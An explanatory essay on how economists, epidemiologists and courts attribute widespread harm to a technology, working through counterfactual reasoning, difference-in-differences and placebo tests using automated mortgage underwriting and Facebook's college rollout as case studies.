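# Attributing widespread social harm to a technology after the fact

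## What has to be shown before a technology can be blamed

Attributing harm to a technology means deciding, after the harm has occurred, how much of it the technology caused. Economists, epidemiologists, historians and courts all do this, with different methods and standards of proof. It is fairly routine when a machine fails in front of witnesses, but much harder when the harm reaches millions of people, builds up over years and has several plausible causes. Two long-running disputes, one over mortgage software and one over social media, show most of the difficulties.

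In the early 1990s, American loan officers mostly decided by hand whether a mortgage application met the lending rules. From the middle of the decade, software took over much of that work, a practice called automated underwriting. The system released in 1995 by Freddie Mac, one of two large government-sponsored buyers of mortgages, also applied new rules, which analysts had estimated from data on how past loans performed. Critics can argue that these rules let households borrow more on the same income, that the extra borrowing raised house prices, and that the software therefore helped start the boom that ended in the crisis of 2008. In *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025) argue for the first two claims, but say only that the software "could have played a role in the early stages" of the boom. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2019)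 concluded that the technology did not materially affect house prices. They assumed that lenders adopted it at once, and they saw no faster price growth in lower-income areas. Other economists explain the boom by loans to lower-income borrowers, or by a general belief that prices would keep rising, and neither explanation needs the software.

Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, argue that the move of teenage social life onto social media in the early 2010s contributed substantially to the rise in depression and anxiety that followed in many Western countries. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in the harm to one young woman and awarded her $3 million in damages. Meta has appealed, and its spokesperson called teenagers' mental health "profoundly complex" and denied that anyone could trace it to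 one app (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). Meta has also paid to settle cases with 47 states in August (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026) and with a single plaintiff in October (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). A settlement ends a lawsuit without deciding what caused the harm. Researchers have not agreed on the cause either, and some hold that heavy use is only correlated with poor mental health. Haidt and Rausch say they are "making the case for the prosecution" and urge readers to read the critics too.

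### Harm without a wreck

A diffuse harm is spread thinly over many people, with no single event at which it happened. After a plane crash, investigators can recover the flight recorder, find the cracked part and ask whether the plane would have landed had the part held. Hardly anyone will dispute that it would have, because planes nearly always land. A diffuse harm leaves no comparable evidence. A teenager's depression looks much the same whether an app or a divorce caused it, and many teenagers were depressed before the apps existed. The harm shows up only as a difference between the actual rate of depression and the rate there would have been without the apps, which nobody has observed.

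The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025), a reference for American judges, also separates disease caused by toxic substances from traumatic injury, and warns that the disease cases often raise difficult questions of factual causation. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2013) describes a typical case. In 2010 the French health agency attributed around 500 deaths over thirty years to Mediator, a diabetes drug that many people took to lose weight. The agency extrapolated this number from two studies of heart valve disease, and the estimate does not identify which people died because of the drug.

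Some of the harms people blame on social media are specific events. Sextortion, for example, has a perpetrator and a date, and often a saved conversation. Haidt and Rausch call such harms direct, and they know of no researcher who denies that millions of adolescents suffer them every year. Researchers disagree about the indirect harms, such as gradually developing anxiety or depression, where attribution becomes a problem of method.

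### Counterfactuals and relative risk

Any claim that a cause had an effect compares two outcomes. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, writes the comparison down using a model he credits to the statistician Donald Rubin. Take a unit u, which can be a person, a household or a town. Let Y(u, t) be the outcome if u gets the treatment t, and Y(u, c) the outcome if the same u gets the alternative c. These are the two potential outcomes, and the effect of t on u is

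Y(u, t) − Y(u, c).

Showing that a technology harmed someone requires comparing what happened to them with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the technology. If a girl opened an Instagram account at twelve, no one can observe how her adolescence would have gone without it. Holland calls the impossibility of observing both outcomes on the same unit, in this case a person, the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

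Statisticians get round the problem by giving up on the single unit and estimating an average. If a coin toss decides who gets t and who gets c, the two groups differ only by chance, and the difference between their average outcomes estimates the average effect. When people choose for themselves, something else creeps in. Holland shows that, if the effect is the same for everybody,

observed difference = average effect + (what the exposed would have averaged without exposure − what the unexposed averaged).

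The term in brackets biases most raw comparisons. If unhappy teenagers turn to their phones more than happy ones do, the term is above zero, and a survey will overstate the app's harm by including unhappiness that came first. The average effect is limited too because, as Holland notes, it may be irrelevant to a particular person when the effect varies a lot from person to person.

Holland insists that an effect is always relative to another cause, so whoever blames a technology has to choose a counterfactual baseline, which is the world without the technology but with whatever would have taken its place. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan mention that the mortgage lender Countrywide had rolled out its own automated underwriting system in 1993, and that the insurer PMI had been working since the 1980s on one that scored risk statistically. If Freddie Mac had not released its system, lenders might have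 bought a similar one a little later. The effect of Freddie Mac's system against that baseline could be much smaller than its effect compared with loan officers deciding by hand. Similarly, a baseline for social media has to include what American teenagers would otherwise do with the nearly five hours a day they now spend on it.

Investigators cannot always choose the baseline from data alone. Dawid and colleagues give the example of governments suing tobacco companies to recover the healthcare costs of smoking. The companies could argue that smoking may save the health service money because smokers die younger. Courts have usually refused to hear this argument. As a matter of policy, they compare the actual world with one in which everybody lives exactly as long but in better health, even though no change in smoking could have produced that world.

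Epidemiologists often state an effect as a relative risk, which is the rate of harm among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed. A relative risk of 1 means no difference. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) uses the classic example of the studies by Doll and Hill, in which people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about 10 times the rate of nonsmokers, a relative risk of 10. Relative risk does not by itself show how much harm there is. An exposure that triples the risk of a disease that strikes one person in 100,000 adds two cases per 100,000. Where 20 people in 100 are already depressed, an exposure that raises the risk of depression by only a tenth adds 2,000 cases per 100,000.

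A diffuse harm can be enormous in total while its relative risk stays close to 1, and at that level small flaws in the comparison can make the result unreliable. The Mediator studies show how large such flaws can be. One compared 27 patients who had unexplained valve disease with 54 who did not, and found a raw odds ratio of about 40. (The odds ratio is close to the relative risk when a disease is rare.) Adjusting for body weight, diabetes and use of a related drug reduced it to 17, and a separate study of more than a million diabetic patients found a relative risk of 3.1. The increase in risk is still clear after corrections of this size, but they would wipe out a relative risk of 1.1.

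### General and specific causation

General causation means that a technology can cause a given kind of harm, and specific causation means that it caused the harm to a particular person or place. Studies of groups provide evidence about general causation. Green and colleagues warn that using them to decide what happened to one plaintiff is "beyond the limits of epidemiology", though courts have found probabilistic ways to do it.

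A claim can fail on either general or specific causation. In *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, Dawid and Musio (2021) give the example of the litigation over Lipitor, a cholesterol drug. More than three thousand women sued its maker, Pfizer, claiming that the drug had given them diabetes. The court ruled that they had not established general causation for doses of 10, 20 and 40 milligrams, but let the question go forward for 80 milligrams. It then held that specific causation could not be established in either of the two test cases. Even if general causation had been established at 80 milligrams, each woman would still have had to prove that the drug caused her own diabetes.

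### Forward from a cause, back from an effect

Specific causation is harder to show partly because it requires reasoning from an outcome back to its cause. To explain this, Dawid and colleagues describe Ann, who has a headache and wonders whether to take an aspirin. Hers is a question about the effects of causes. In a well-run trial, 30 percent of those who took aspirin recovered within half an hour, against 12 percent of those who did not. If Ann resembles the people in the trial, she has what she needs to decide.

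Now suppose that Ann took the aspirin and her headache went away. Whether the aspirin cured her is a question about the cause of an effect, and the same trial no longer gives a definite answer. Suppose 30 of 100 people like Ann recover after taking aspirin, and 12 of the 100 would have recovered without it. If those 12 are all among the 30, the aspirin cured the other 18, and the chance that it cured Ann is 18 in 30, or 60 percent. But the figures also fit a stranger possibility, that aspirin prolongs the headaches of those 12. Then none of the 30 would have recovered without it, and the chance is 100 percent. A bigger trial of the same kind cannot narrow the range, because nobody can be observed both with and without the pill.

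Dawid and Musio explain that attribution is difficult because both events are already known. A patient took Lipitor and has diabetes, and only the link between them is in doubt. Data can put a probability on an unknown event, such as whether she will develop diabetes or, given that she has it, whether she took the drug. Holland therefore chose to study the effects of causes, where he thought measurement could contribute. John Stuart Mill had observed in 1843 that these were "far more accessible to our study".

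A question about a whole population falls between Ann's two questions. Both stories about the aspirin have 18 extra recoveries per 100 people, so the net harm can be counted without knowing who was harmed. This makes the population question easier to answer than the plaintiff's. But it still requires knowing the rate of harm a past population would have had without the technology, and nobody can now run a trial on the teenagers of 2012 to measure it.

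Haidt and Rausch base their argument on the difference between two questions. The product safety question is whether ordinary use of social media harms its young users now. The historical trends question is whether the spread of social media caused the earlier rise in mental illness across whole populations. They grant that the historical question is harder, and that surveys and experiments run today cannot settle it on their own. But they argue that if the platforms harm millions of adolescents a year, it is more plausible that the platforms also raised national rates of mental illness.

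Evidence that social media harms people today makes it more plausible that it caused the earlier rise in harm, but this support is weaker than it looks because the product has changed. About one and a half of the nearly five hours a day spent on social media go to TikTok, which did not exist in 2012, so today's feeds could be harmful without having driven a rise that began before them. Conversely, an experiment in which a few people quit an app might find little effect even if the app's arrival had altered social life for everyone, including people who never used it. Such effects of one person's use on others are called spillovers. In a study that Haidt and Rausch cite, students wanted $59 on average to give up TikTok for a month, but would have paid to give it up if most of their campus did the same.

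Mortgage software also raises two separate questions: whether new lending rules push up house prices in the neighbourhoods where lenders adopt them first, and whether those rules explain a national boom.

### Four steps

A full attribution has to get through four steps:

1. An effect, measured somewhere. Some comparison shows that people or places with the technology fared worse than they would have without it.
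2. Its share of the total change. The measured effect, scaled up to everyone exposed, accounts for a stated part of the rise in the harm.
3. Its division among joint causes. Where the technology did damage only in combination with something else, there is a defensible way of splitting the result.
4. Its assignment to persons and companies. Particular people suffered the harm, and particular firms answer for it.

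Not every purpose requires all four steps. A regulator writing rules for next year may need only a measured effect. The Los Angeles jury reached a verdict about one woman without having to work out what share of a national trend the platforms caused. But anyone who wants a named company to pay for its share of a national harm has to complete all four, and completing one step doesn't guarantee that the next can be completed.

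Suppose a navigation app steers drivers off the main roads and through side streets. As it spreads through a region, pedestrian injuries there rise from 1,000 a year to 1,500. A licensing dispute happens to keep the app out of a few towns. Researchers compare those towns with the rest and find that the app raises injuries by 4 percent. Without it, the region would still have had about 1,440 injuries. The app therefore accounts for only about 60 of the 500 extra injuries, too few to support the claim that it caused the rise.

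Suppose an app that diverts cars raises pedestrian injuries by 36 percent, from about 1,100 to 1,500, and so accounts for 400 of a total rise of 500. Suppose also that councils had begun switching off street lights at night, and that the 400 injuries occurred only where diverted cars met dark streets. Without either the app or the darkness, none of the 400 would have happened. If each is blamed for every injury it was necessary for, the two together account for 800 injuries, although the rise was only 500. Even if somebody finds a fair way to divide the blame, an injured pedestrian who goes to court is one of 1,500, of whom about 1,100 would have been hurt anyway. On those figures alone, and assuming the app never spared anyone an injury, the chance that she was hurt because of the app is about 27 percent. If two firms sell such apps and the driver kept no record of the route, she also cannot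 tell which firm to sue.

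## Natural experiments: automated underwriting and house prices

The licensing dispute that kept the navigation app out of a few towns created a natural experiment, because it determined which places got the technology for reasons unrelated to the harm. A real one occurred in the mid-1990s, when two rival mortgage software systems reached American lenders at almost the same time. One introduced new rules about how much a household could borrow, while the other applied the old rules faster.

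### From knockout rules to default models

Before the mid-1990s, a loan officer checked each application against a list of limits, which *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019) calls knockout rules. One rule capped the loan relative to the value of the house, and another capped the share of gross monthly income that went to debt payments. This share, the debt-to-income ratio, was usually capped at about 36 percent when car loans and other debts were included. Officers had some discretion and might forgive a high ratio if the down payment was large, but they had to judge such trade-offs from experience. Mortgage defaults are rare, so one officer would hardly ever see enough of them to learn which trade-offs were safe.

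Lenders tried two ways of handing this work to computers. The first was to imitate human underwriting. Countrywide's system copied the decisions of expert underwriters, and Desktop Underwriter, from Freddie Mac's rival Fannie Mae, began by applying the company's existing written guidelines. The second, which Freddie Mac used, was to estimate from past loans which features of an application predicted default. The down payment and credit score predicted it well, but the debt-to-income ratio did so only weakly once Freddie Mac had accounted for everything else.

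There is a plausible reason why a large down payment would prevent more defaults than a low debt-to-income ratio. A family that can no longer pay can usually sell the house and clear the loan, unless the house has become worth less than the debt. Many defaults therefore require both a fall in the value of the house and a shock such as a job loss. A large down payment protects against the fall in value, but a low debt-to-income ratio does little about the job loss, because someone with no income can't make a payment of 30 percent of their old salary any more than one of 50 percent.

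Freddie Mac put these findings into a one-page worksheet that gave each loan a number of risk units. A loan could have at most 15 and still pass. Foote and colleagues use the worksheet to score hypothetical borrowers, including two who make 10 percent down payments. The first has a debt-to-income ratio above 50.5 percent, which adds 30 units, and a credit score above 790, which subtracts 16, so the loan passes with 14. The second has a debt-to-income ratio below 32.6 percent but a credit score of 640, and the loan fails with 17. A loan officer who looked only at the 36 percent limit on debt-to-income ratios would have rejected the first loan and approved the second.

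In a test, the worksheet identified risky loans better than human underwriters did. Freddie Mac used it to score 700 doubtful loans in a few hours, while underwriters spent six months reviewing about 1,000. The worksheet and the underwriters each approved roughly half. Over the following three years, the loans that failed the worksheet went into foreclosure at almost three times the rate of those that passed. The loans the underwriters had rejected performed about as well as the ones they had approved.

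Loan Prospector, the system Freddie Mac released in 1995, used statistical rules of this kind. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan cite a 1996 newspaper report of approvals at debt-to-income ratios as high as 72 percent, twice the usual manual limit. In the early years such approvals generally went to people with good credit, large down payments or substantial savings. By 1999 both companies were accepting high ratios much more widely.

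Lenders adopted the systems slowly. In November 1995 a Loan Prospector approval cost about $400, on top of equipment and training, and neither company accepted approvals from the other's software. In the first half of 1997 less than a quarter of eligible loans went through either system. Usage jumped in 1998, when a wave of refinancing would otherwise have forced lenders to hire many more underwriters. By 2002, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006), lenders were using one of the two systems or their own software for about two-thirds of all home mortgages.

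### Difference-in-differences

If a household can borrow more on the same income, it can bid more for a house. Comparing Loan Prospector's users with other lenders in 1996 isn't enough to show whether this pushed prices up, because its users may always have made larger loans. Comparing the same lenders in 1993 and 1996 isn't enough either, because interest rates and much else changed in those years.

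Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons:

effect = (exposed group after − exposed group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before).

If large loans rise from 20 to 25 percent of lending in one group and from 18 to 21 percent in the other, the estimated effect is 5 − 3 = 2 percentage points. The subtraction removes any permanent difference between the groups and any change that affected both equally. The remainder is the effect of the technology, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. Nobody can verify it directly, because it concerns what would have happened without the technology.

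The choice of comparison group therefore matters a lot, because lenders that adopt new software early may also be the ones planning to expand. To address this, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compare the nine initial users of Loan Prospector with the seventeen initial users of Desktop Underwriter. Both groups chose to automate early and at the same time, but only the first got new lending rules, so the difference between them should reflect the rules rather than automation. The comparison has to stop in 1996 because Fannie Mae adopted very similar rules around 1997.

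For a loan i, made in year t by lender l to a borrower in ZIP code z and income group n, and sold to a buyer of type p, their regression is

HighLTI(i) = α(l,n,p) + γ(z,n,p,t) + β · LP(l) · Post(t) + ε(i).

HighLTI is 1 if the loan exceeds 2.5 times the borrower's annual income, and 0 otherwise. It stands in for the debt-to-income ratio, which the data do not include. In 1995, payments on a loan of that size, including taxes and insurance, took about 27.5 percent of income, so a household with other debt payments of 8.5 percent would just have reached the old limit of 36 percent. α controls for each lender's usual practice with each kind of customer and loan. γ controls for whatever happened that year to borrowers in the same ZIP code and income group whose loans went to the same type of buyer. LP is 1 for Loan Prospector's users, Post is 1 from 1994, when the pilots began, and ε is the error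 term. The coefficient β is the difference-in-differences.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan estimate β at about 2 percentage points, on a base of 22 percent. The average loan also grew by about 5 percent of the borrower's annual income, from about twice that income. A local housing boom can't easily explain these results, because the loans being compared are from the same ZIP code and year.

The estimate also varies by loan type, as it should if the new rules were responsible. Loan Prospector could do little to enlarge government-insured loans or loans sold to Fannie Mae, because these had to meet other requirements. The share of large loans did not change in this group but rose by 5 percentage points among all other loans. A lender that had become more willing to take risks in 1994 would probably have made larger loans in both groups.

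I would trust the direction of this result more than its precision, because the sample's 675,032 loans come from only about 26 lenders. A change of strategy at two or three large ones could move the average. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan treat a lender's business with each income group as a separate unit when they calculate the uncertainty. If lenders change policy for all their customers at once, the true uncertainty is larger than they report.

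### Instruments and placebos

A lender that already wanted to make bigger loans might have chosen Loan Prospector for its looser rules. Economists would then wrongly attribute the effects of the lender's decision to the software. They try to avoid this mistake by using an instrument, which is something that pushed lenders towards one system but could not have affected the outcome except through that choice.

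Lenders tended to choose the software of whichever company, Freddie Mac or Fannie Mae, had bought most of their loans. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan therefore classify each lender by its loan sales in 1992, before either system existed, and use only the part of its later software choice that those sales predict. With this method, the estimated rise in large loans is 2.4 points, slightly above the original estimate.

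The instrument would fail if selling to Freddie Mac mattered after 1994 for some reason other than automated underwriting. Foote and colleagues describe one possible reason. In July 1995, Freddie Mac wrote to its lenders that an excellent credit record could make up for a somewhat high debt-to-income ratio, and underwriters could follow that advice by hand, without buying any software. Fannie Mae recommended the same credit-score cut-offs within a few months, so the two companies' lenders probably did not differ much for long, but the letter could still have biased the comparison.

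One check is a placebo test, which repeats the analysis on a group that the treatment should not have affected. If an "effect" appears there too, something is wrong with the design. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan matched each early adopter with similar lenders that had adopted neither system early. If ties to Freddie Mac were raising house prices by some route other than its software, they should also have raised prices where these lenders did business.

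### What happened to house prices

To study prices, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan move from loans to places. They measure a ZIP code's exposure as the share of its 1993 loans that came from Loan Prospector's first users. The shares date from before the systems arrived, so later events cannot have altered them. The regression is

log Price(z,t) = δ(z) + γ(d,t) + β(t) · LP(z)/SD + α(t) · X(z) + ε(z,t).

Here δ absorbs each ZIP code's permanent price level, and γ absorbs each year's price changes in the ZIP code's region of the country, d. X holds characteristics such as household income and how easily builders can add houses. It also holds the combined share of all the early adopters, so the regression compares places where early adopters were equally common but had chosen different systems. Dividing exposure by its standard deviation, SD, makes 100β(t) the percentage difference in prices, relative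 to 1993, associated with one more standard deviation of exposure, or 4.4 percentage points of the local market.

The regression has a separate β for each year, so it also shows what happened before the software arrived. Between 1990 and 1993, prices in more exposed and less exposed places moved together, and after the rollout they diverged. The earlier similarity makes parallel trends more believable, although it can't rule out some other change that began in 1994 and affected the same places.

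| Comparison | Price effect by 1996, percent | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to Loan Prospector's first users | 1.76 | 0.44 |
| The same, using 1992 sales as the instrument | 1.82 | 0.49 |
| Placebo: exposure to similar lenders | −0.07 | 0.36 |
| Placebo: similar lenders' ties to Freddie Mac | −0.05 | 0.41 |
| Exposure to Desktop Underwriter's first users | −0.64 | 0.41 |

As a rough guide, an estimate within two standard errors of zero could easily be due to chance. By that measure, only the first two of the five rows show an effect. The placebo for ties to Freddie Mac is the one that addresses the concern about the 1995 letter, because lenders with those ties would have received the same advice.

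The last row, which uses matched lenders as the comparison, concerns automation without new rules. Desktop Underwriter's first users cut the time from application to closing by about 3 days, and Loan Prospector's users cut theirs by 3.6. But prices did not rise detectably where Desktop Underwriter's users were common. The rules seem to have raised prices, so a company accused of causing the rise could fairly reply that the harm came from the policy it automated rather than from automating mortgages.

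The size of the price effect is harder to accept than its sign. A ZIP code with one standard deviation more exposure gets 4.4 more of every 100 loans from these lenders. If the share of their loans that were large rose by 2 points, the share in the whole ZIP code should rise by about 0.09 points. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan's estimate is 0.96 points, more than ten times as much. Vickery (2021), in *Discussion of: Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom*, raised much the same problem with an early draft, asking how lenders with such a small market share could have had such large effects.

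Spillovers could account for some of the gap. Competitors may have loosened their own standards to keep customers, and once prices rise, all borrowers in the area need larger loans. The lender-level regression would miss both effects because it compares lenders within the same ZIP code. But there would need to be evidence that competitors did respond. Until then, it remains possible that the exposed ZIP codes differed in some way that the controls and placebos did not catch.

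Some of the estimates have also changed between drafts. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2024), in *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom*, reported that Loan Prospector raised the share of large loans by around 30 percent. The January 2025 version gave 18 percent, and the 2026 revision gives about 10. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the starting share was 15 percent in the 2025 version and is 22 percent in the revision. The price estimate has changed much less. In the 2025 version, an extra 3.6 points of market share was associated with an extra 1.5 percentage points of price growth by 1997, almost the same effect per point of market share as in the revision.

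After 1996 the price gap continued to widen for several years, even though Fannie Mae's lenders now had similar rules. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan suggest that buyers saw prices rising and expected them to keep rising. Their simple model, in which households extrapolate from past growth, roughly reproduces the pattern. They treat this as suggestive, since much else had happened by then. Looser lending and optimism therefore need not be rival explanations, because one could have led to the other.

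### Prices that move together

When many lenders use the same underwriting software, a change to its rules affects all of them at once. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan therefore asked whether house prices began to move together more closely in counties whose lenders used the same system.

Let S(i,k) be the share of county i's market that lender k held in 1993. For the lenders k that first adopted Loan Prospector, the extra connection between counties i and j is

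ΔH(i,j) = [Σ S(i,k)] · [Σ S(j,k)] − Σ S(i,k) · S(j,k).

The first part treats all these lenders as a single bank. The second part subtracts the connection that already existed because some of them did business in both counties. If one Loan Prospector lender held 10 percent of the market in one county and a different one held 10 percent in the other, the two counties would have a ΔH of 0.01.

For a pair like that, the correlation between the two counties' annual price growth rose by an estimated 0.27 in the years after adoption. But few pairs were so closely connected, and a one-standard-deviation increase in ΔH raised the correlation by only about 0.01. Shared use of Desktop Underwriter made no detectable difference between 1994 and 1998. An effect appears only when the sample extends to 2003, by which time Fannie Mae had changed its rules. That timing fits the idea that common rules, rather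 than the shared software itself, made prices move together.

### Inferring the cause from who borrowed

Foote and colleagues approach the question from a different direction. They have no comparison group. They ask what pattern of borrowing each possible cause would have left, and look for it in national data. For each year t they estimate

D(i,t) = α(t) + β(t) · I(i,t) + ε(i,t),

where D is the logarithm of a borrower's new mortgage and I is the logarithm of the borrower's income. The slope β is roughly the percentage by which the mortgage grows when income is 1 percent higher. Limits on debt relative to income should bind poorer households hardest. If lenders relax the limits, those households borrow more, richer ones carry on as before, and the slope gets flatter. If everybody expects house prices to rise, households at all incomes borrow more, and the slope stays where it was.

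The slope fell during the 1990s but stopped falling in the 2000s, even as mortgages grew rapidly. Foote and colleagues conclude that technology loosened lending in the 1990s, and that optimism about house prices drove the boom that followed. People sometimes overstate their income on mortgage applications, but the results are similar in mortgage records and a government housing survey. Foote and colleagues also find that home ownership rose most among young people with some college education. This group would gain most from a rule that gave less weight to current income, because they had low incomes at the time but could expect higher ones later.

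In an earlier version of *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit*, Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2018) also found that, within cities, house prices in low-income ZIP codes did not rise relative to those in richer ones until 2002. They attributed this to homes moving from renting to owning, at a net rate of 247,000 a year between 1997 and 1999. If new buyers can take over homes that landlords used to rent out, more people can own homes without a large rise in prices.

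Johnson and Tzur-Ilan object to drawing causal conclusions from a comparison of income groups. In their data, Loan Prospector increased borrowing at all income levels, so there was no reason to expect prices to rise faster in poor areas, and the lack of a faster rise there is weak evidence of whether the software raised prices. They also reject the assumption that lenders adopted the systems at once, because growth in usage matches growth in national prices more closely than the release date does.

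I think the first objection is right in principle, an economist might add, but the evidence for it is thin.

The estimated rise in large loans is 1.3 points smaller for the poorest quarter of borrowers than for the richest, with a standard error of 2.3. This estimate is too imprecise to show that the effect was the same across income groups. The data are also compatible with an effect that is 2 or 3 points larger for the poorest than for the richest, a difference about the size of the whole average effect.

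The slope evidence also has a weakness, because the slope in the mortgage records was already falling from 1990, four years before the first pilot of Loan Prospector. Foote and colleagues accept that government policy may explain some of the early decline, since Freddie Mac relaxed its limits for some lower-income borrowers in 1992. They attribute the rest to technology, mainly because the slope stayed low after the boom ended and policy changed. That inference is reasonable, but it cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of the credit scores that lenders were starting to use by hand.

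The two studies also disagree less about the 2000s than they seem to. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan's main estimates end in 1996, and their method removes the effect of anything that raised prices everywhere, including national optimism. They need further assumptions to turn their local estimates into a national figure, such as their 16 percent price growth between 1993 and 2005. Foote and colleagues allowed in 2018 that the new technology may have made the boom larger by helping people act on optimistic beliefs.

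### The older dispute over debt and income

Economists had already been arguing for a decade about who borrowed. In *The Consequences of Mortgage Credit Expansion* (2009), Mian and Sufi found that mortgage credit grew unusually fast between 2002 and 2005 in ZIP codes with many subprime borrowers, and that defaults later rose most there. They blamed an expansion in the supply of credit. In *Loan originations and defaults in the mortgage crisis* (2016), Adelino, Schoar and Severino replied that borrowing had grown at all income levels and credit scores, which they thought fitted a boom driven by buyers' demand.

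Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. Mian and Sufi studied the total amount lent in a ZIP code, which is the number of loans multiplied by their average size. Adelino and colleagues separated the two and found that poor areas had gained in the number of loans, but not in their relative size. For example, a poor area might go from 100 loans of $100,000 to 150 loans of $110,000, while a rich one goes from 100 loans of $300,000 to 110 loans of $330,000. Total lending would grow by 65 percent in the poor area and 21 percent in the rich one, but the average loan would grow by 10 percent in both.

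A new mortgage often pays off an old one, so more loans do not necessarily mean more debt. In *Cross-Sectional Patterns of Mortgage Debt during the Housing Boom*, Foote, Loewenstein and Willen measured the debt households owed. Between 2001 and 2007, that debt grew by about 73 percent in the poorest fifth of households and 85 percent in the richest fifth.

The disagreement is also about data. Mian and Sufi answered that applicants had exaggerated their incomes, which would make it look as if credit had gone to people who were getting richer. Equitable Growth's *Mortgage fraud, income growth, and credit supply* reports that, across ZIP codes, credit growth and income growth are negatively related if the incomes come from tax records but positively related if they come from mortgage applications. Adelino and colleagues reported in *Loan Originations and Defaults in the Mortgage Crisis: Further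 Evidence* that exaggerated incomes did not drive their results. Foote and colleagues used a housing survey that doesn't rely on mortgage applications, and it supports Adelino and colleagues' results on the size of loans.

Even if Adelino and colleagues are right about who borrowed, that doesn't establish why people borrowed. If Johnson and Tzur-Ilan's result holds up, looser lending increased borrowing across the income distribution in at least one case, so that pattern would be consistent with either explanation. Identifying the cause would then require evidence about particular changes in lending, such as the arrival of Loan Prospector.

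### Defaults and the crisis of 2008

None of the estimates for Loan Prospector measure whether borrowers repaid. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan study loan sizes, processing times and prices, and the data behind their main results end more than a decade before the crisis. The specialised subprime lenders of the 1990s initially showed little interest in either system.

The limited evidence on repayment favours the software. Foote and colleagues report a later test on loans that human underwriters had spent six months reviewing. The 2000 version of Loan Prospector accepted 87 percent of them, against 52 percent for the underwriters, yet the loans it accepted had a lower delinquency rate. But if default usually requires a house to be worth less than its mortgage, a model's record while prices are stable or rising is weak evidence of how its loans will perform when prices fall across the country. A rule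 can pick safer borrowers individually and still raise the house prices their safety depends on, because it lets all of them bid more. A comparison of ZIP codes in 1996 cannot show whether this happened on a scale that mattered in 2008, because that depends on what lenders and investors did in the intervening years.

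## Rollouts and withdrawal experiments: social media and adolescent mental health

Economists could study Loan Prospector because it reached some lenders before others. Facebook spread in much the same way, one college at a time, so for a while only some campuses had it. In most experiments on social media, by contrast, a few people stop using an app while their friends continue. These withdrawal experiments leave the community around each person unchanged, whereas a rollout changes the whole community at once. Much of the argument over social media depends on whether evidence from withdrawal experiments can substitute for evidence from rollouts.

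### Facebook arrives on campus

Facebook began at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to the general public in September 2006. In between, the company admitted one college after another, and students needed an email address from an admitted college to join. By September 2005, the first 100 colleges had an average of 86 users for every 100 undergraduates.

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, worked out when Facebook reached 775 American colleges, mostly from archived copies of its front page, which listed the colleges added most recently. They combined these dates with more than 430,000 responses to a twice-yearly survey of students' health. To protect the colleges' privacy, the survey's owners disclosed only the semester in which each college got Facebook, so the colleges fall into four groups, from spring 2004 to fall 2005.

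Their main regression is a difference-in-differences with several starting dates. For student i at college c, in group g and survey wave t,

Y(i,t) = α(c) + δ(t) + β · Facebook(g,t) + γ · X(i) + ε(i,t).

Y is an index of poor mental health that averages answers about symptoms such as hopelessness and anxiety with answers about diagnosis and treatment. α and δ control for the college and the survey wave, and X controls for characteristics such as age and sex. Facebook is 1 once the college has access.

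Braghieri and colleagues estimate β at 0.085 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.033. They calculate that this is about 22 percent of the effect of losing a job and corresponds to a rise in the share of students with depression from 25 to 27 percent.

The survey didn't record whether students used Facebook, so β measures the effect of Facebook's presence on everybody at a college, including those who never joined. It includes the harm to a student who stayed off Facebook but lost touch with friends who organised their parties there. Investigators need this kind of estimate to know what a technology did to a whole population.

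When colleges get Facebook at different times, the regression also compares colleges that have just got it with colleges that already had it, which can hide a harm that grows over time. Suppose Facebook makes students' mental health 0.05 standard deviations worse in a college's first semester with it and 0.10 worse in the second. College B gets Facebook one semester after College A. In that semester, mental health worsens by 0.05 at B and by another 0.05 at A, so comparing the two shows no effect even though Facebook is harming students at both.

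Econometricians have developed methods that leave out such comparisons. Braghieri and colleagues used four of them and found no sign that the groups were diverging before Facebook arrived. They also found that the harm grew afterwards. But these methods can measure the harm for only two semesters after the semester of arrival, because after that no colleges without Facebook remain for comparison.

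### Harvard and the community colleges

The most serious criticism concerns the order of the rollout, which started with elite universities and reached many community colleges last. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (Eckles, 2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reports that students in the first group already had worse mental health than those in the last, and that the gap was about as large as the effect Braghieri and colleagues attribute to Facebook.

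A gap like this makes the parallel-trends assumption harder to believe. Suppose that 30 percent of students at the elite colleges and 20 percent at the community colleges are depressed, and that something unrelated to Facebook raises both rates by a tenth, to 33 and 22 percent. The rate has risen one point more at the elite colleges, and an analyst who assumes parallel trends will attribute that extra point to Facebook.

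The result also loses statistical significance if either the first or the last group in the rollout is excluded. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059, with a standard error of 0.040. Braghieri and colleagues replied that dropping the first group could bias the average downwards, because its students may have been more vulnerable and had used Facebook for longest. Eckles, who has worked for Facebook and Twitter, accepts this as a point about the size of the average effect. But if those students were more vulnerable, there is also more reason to doubt that their mental health would have followed the same trend as other students'.

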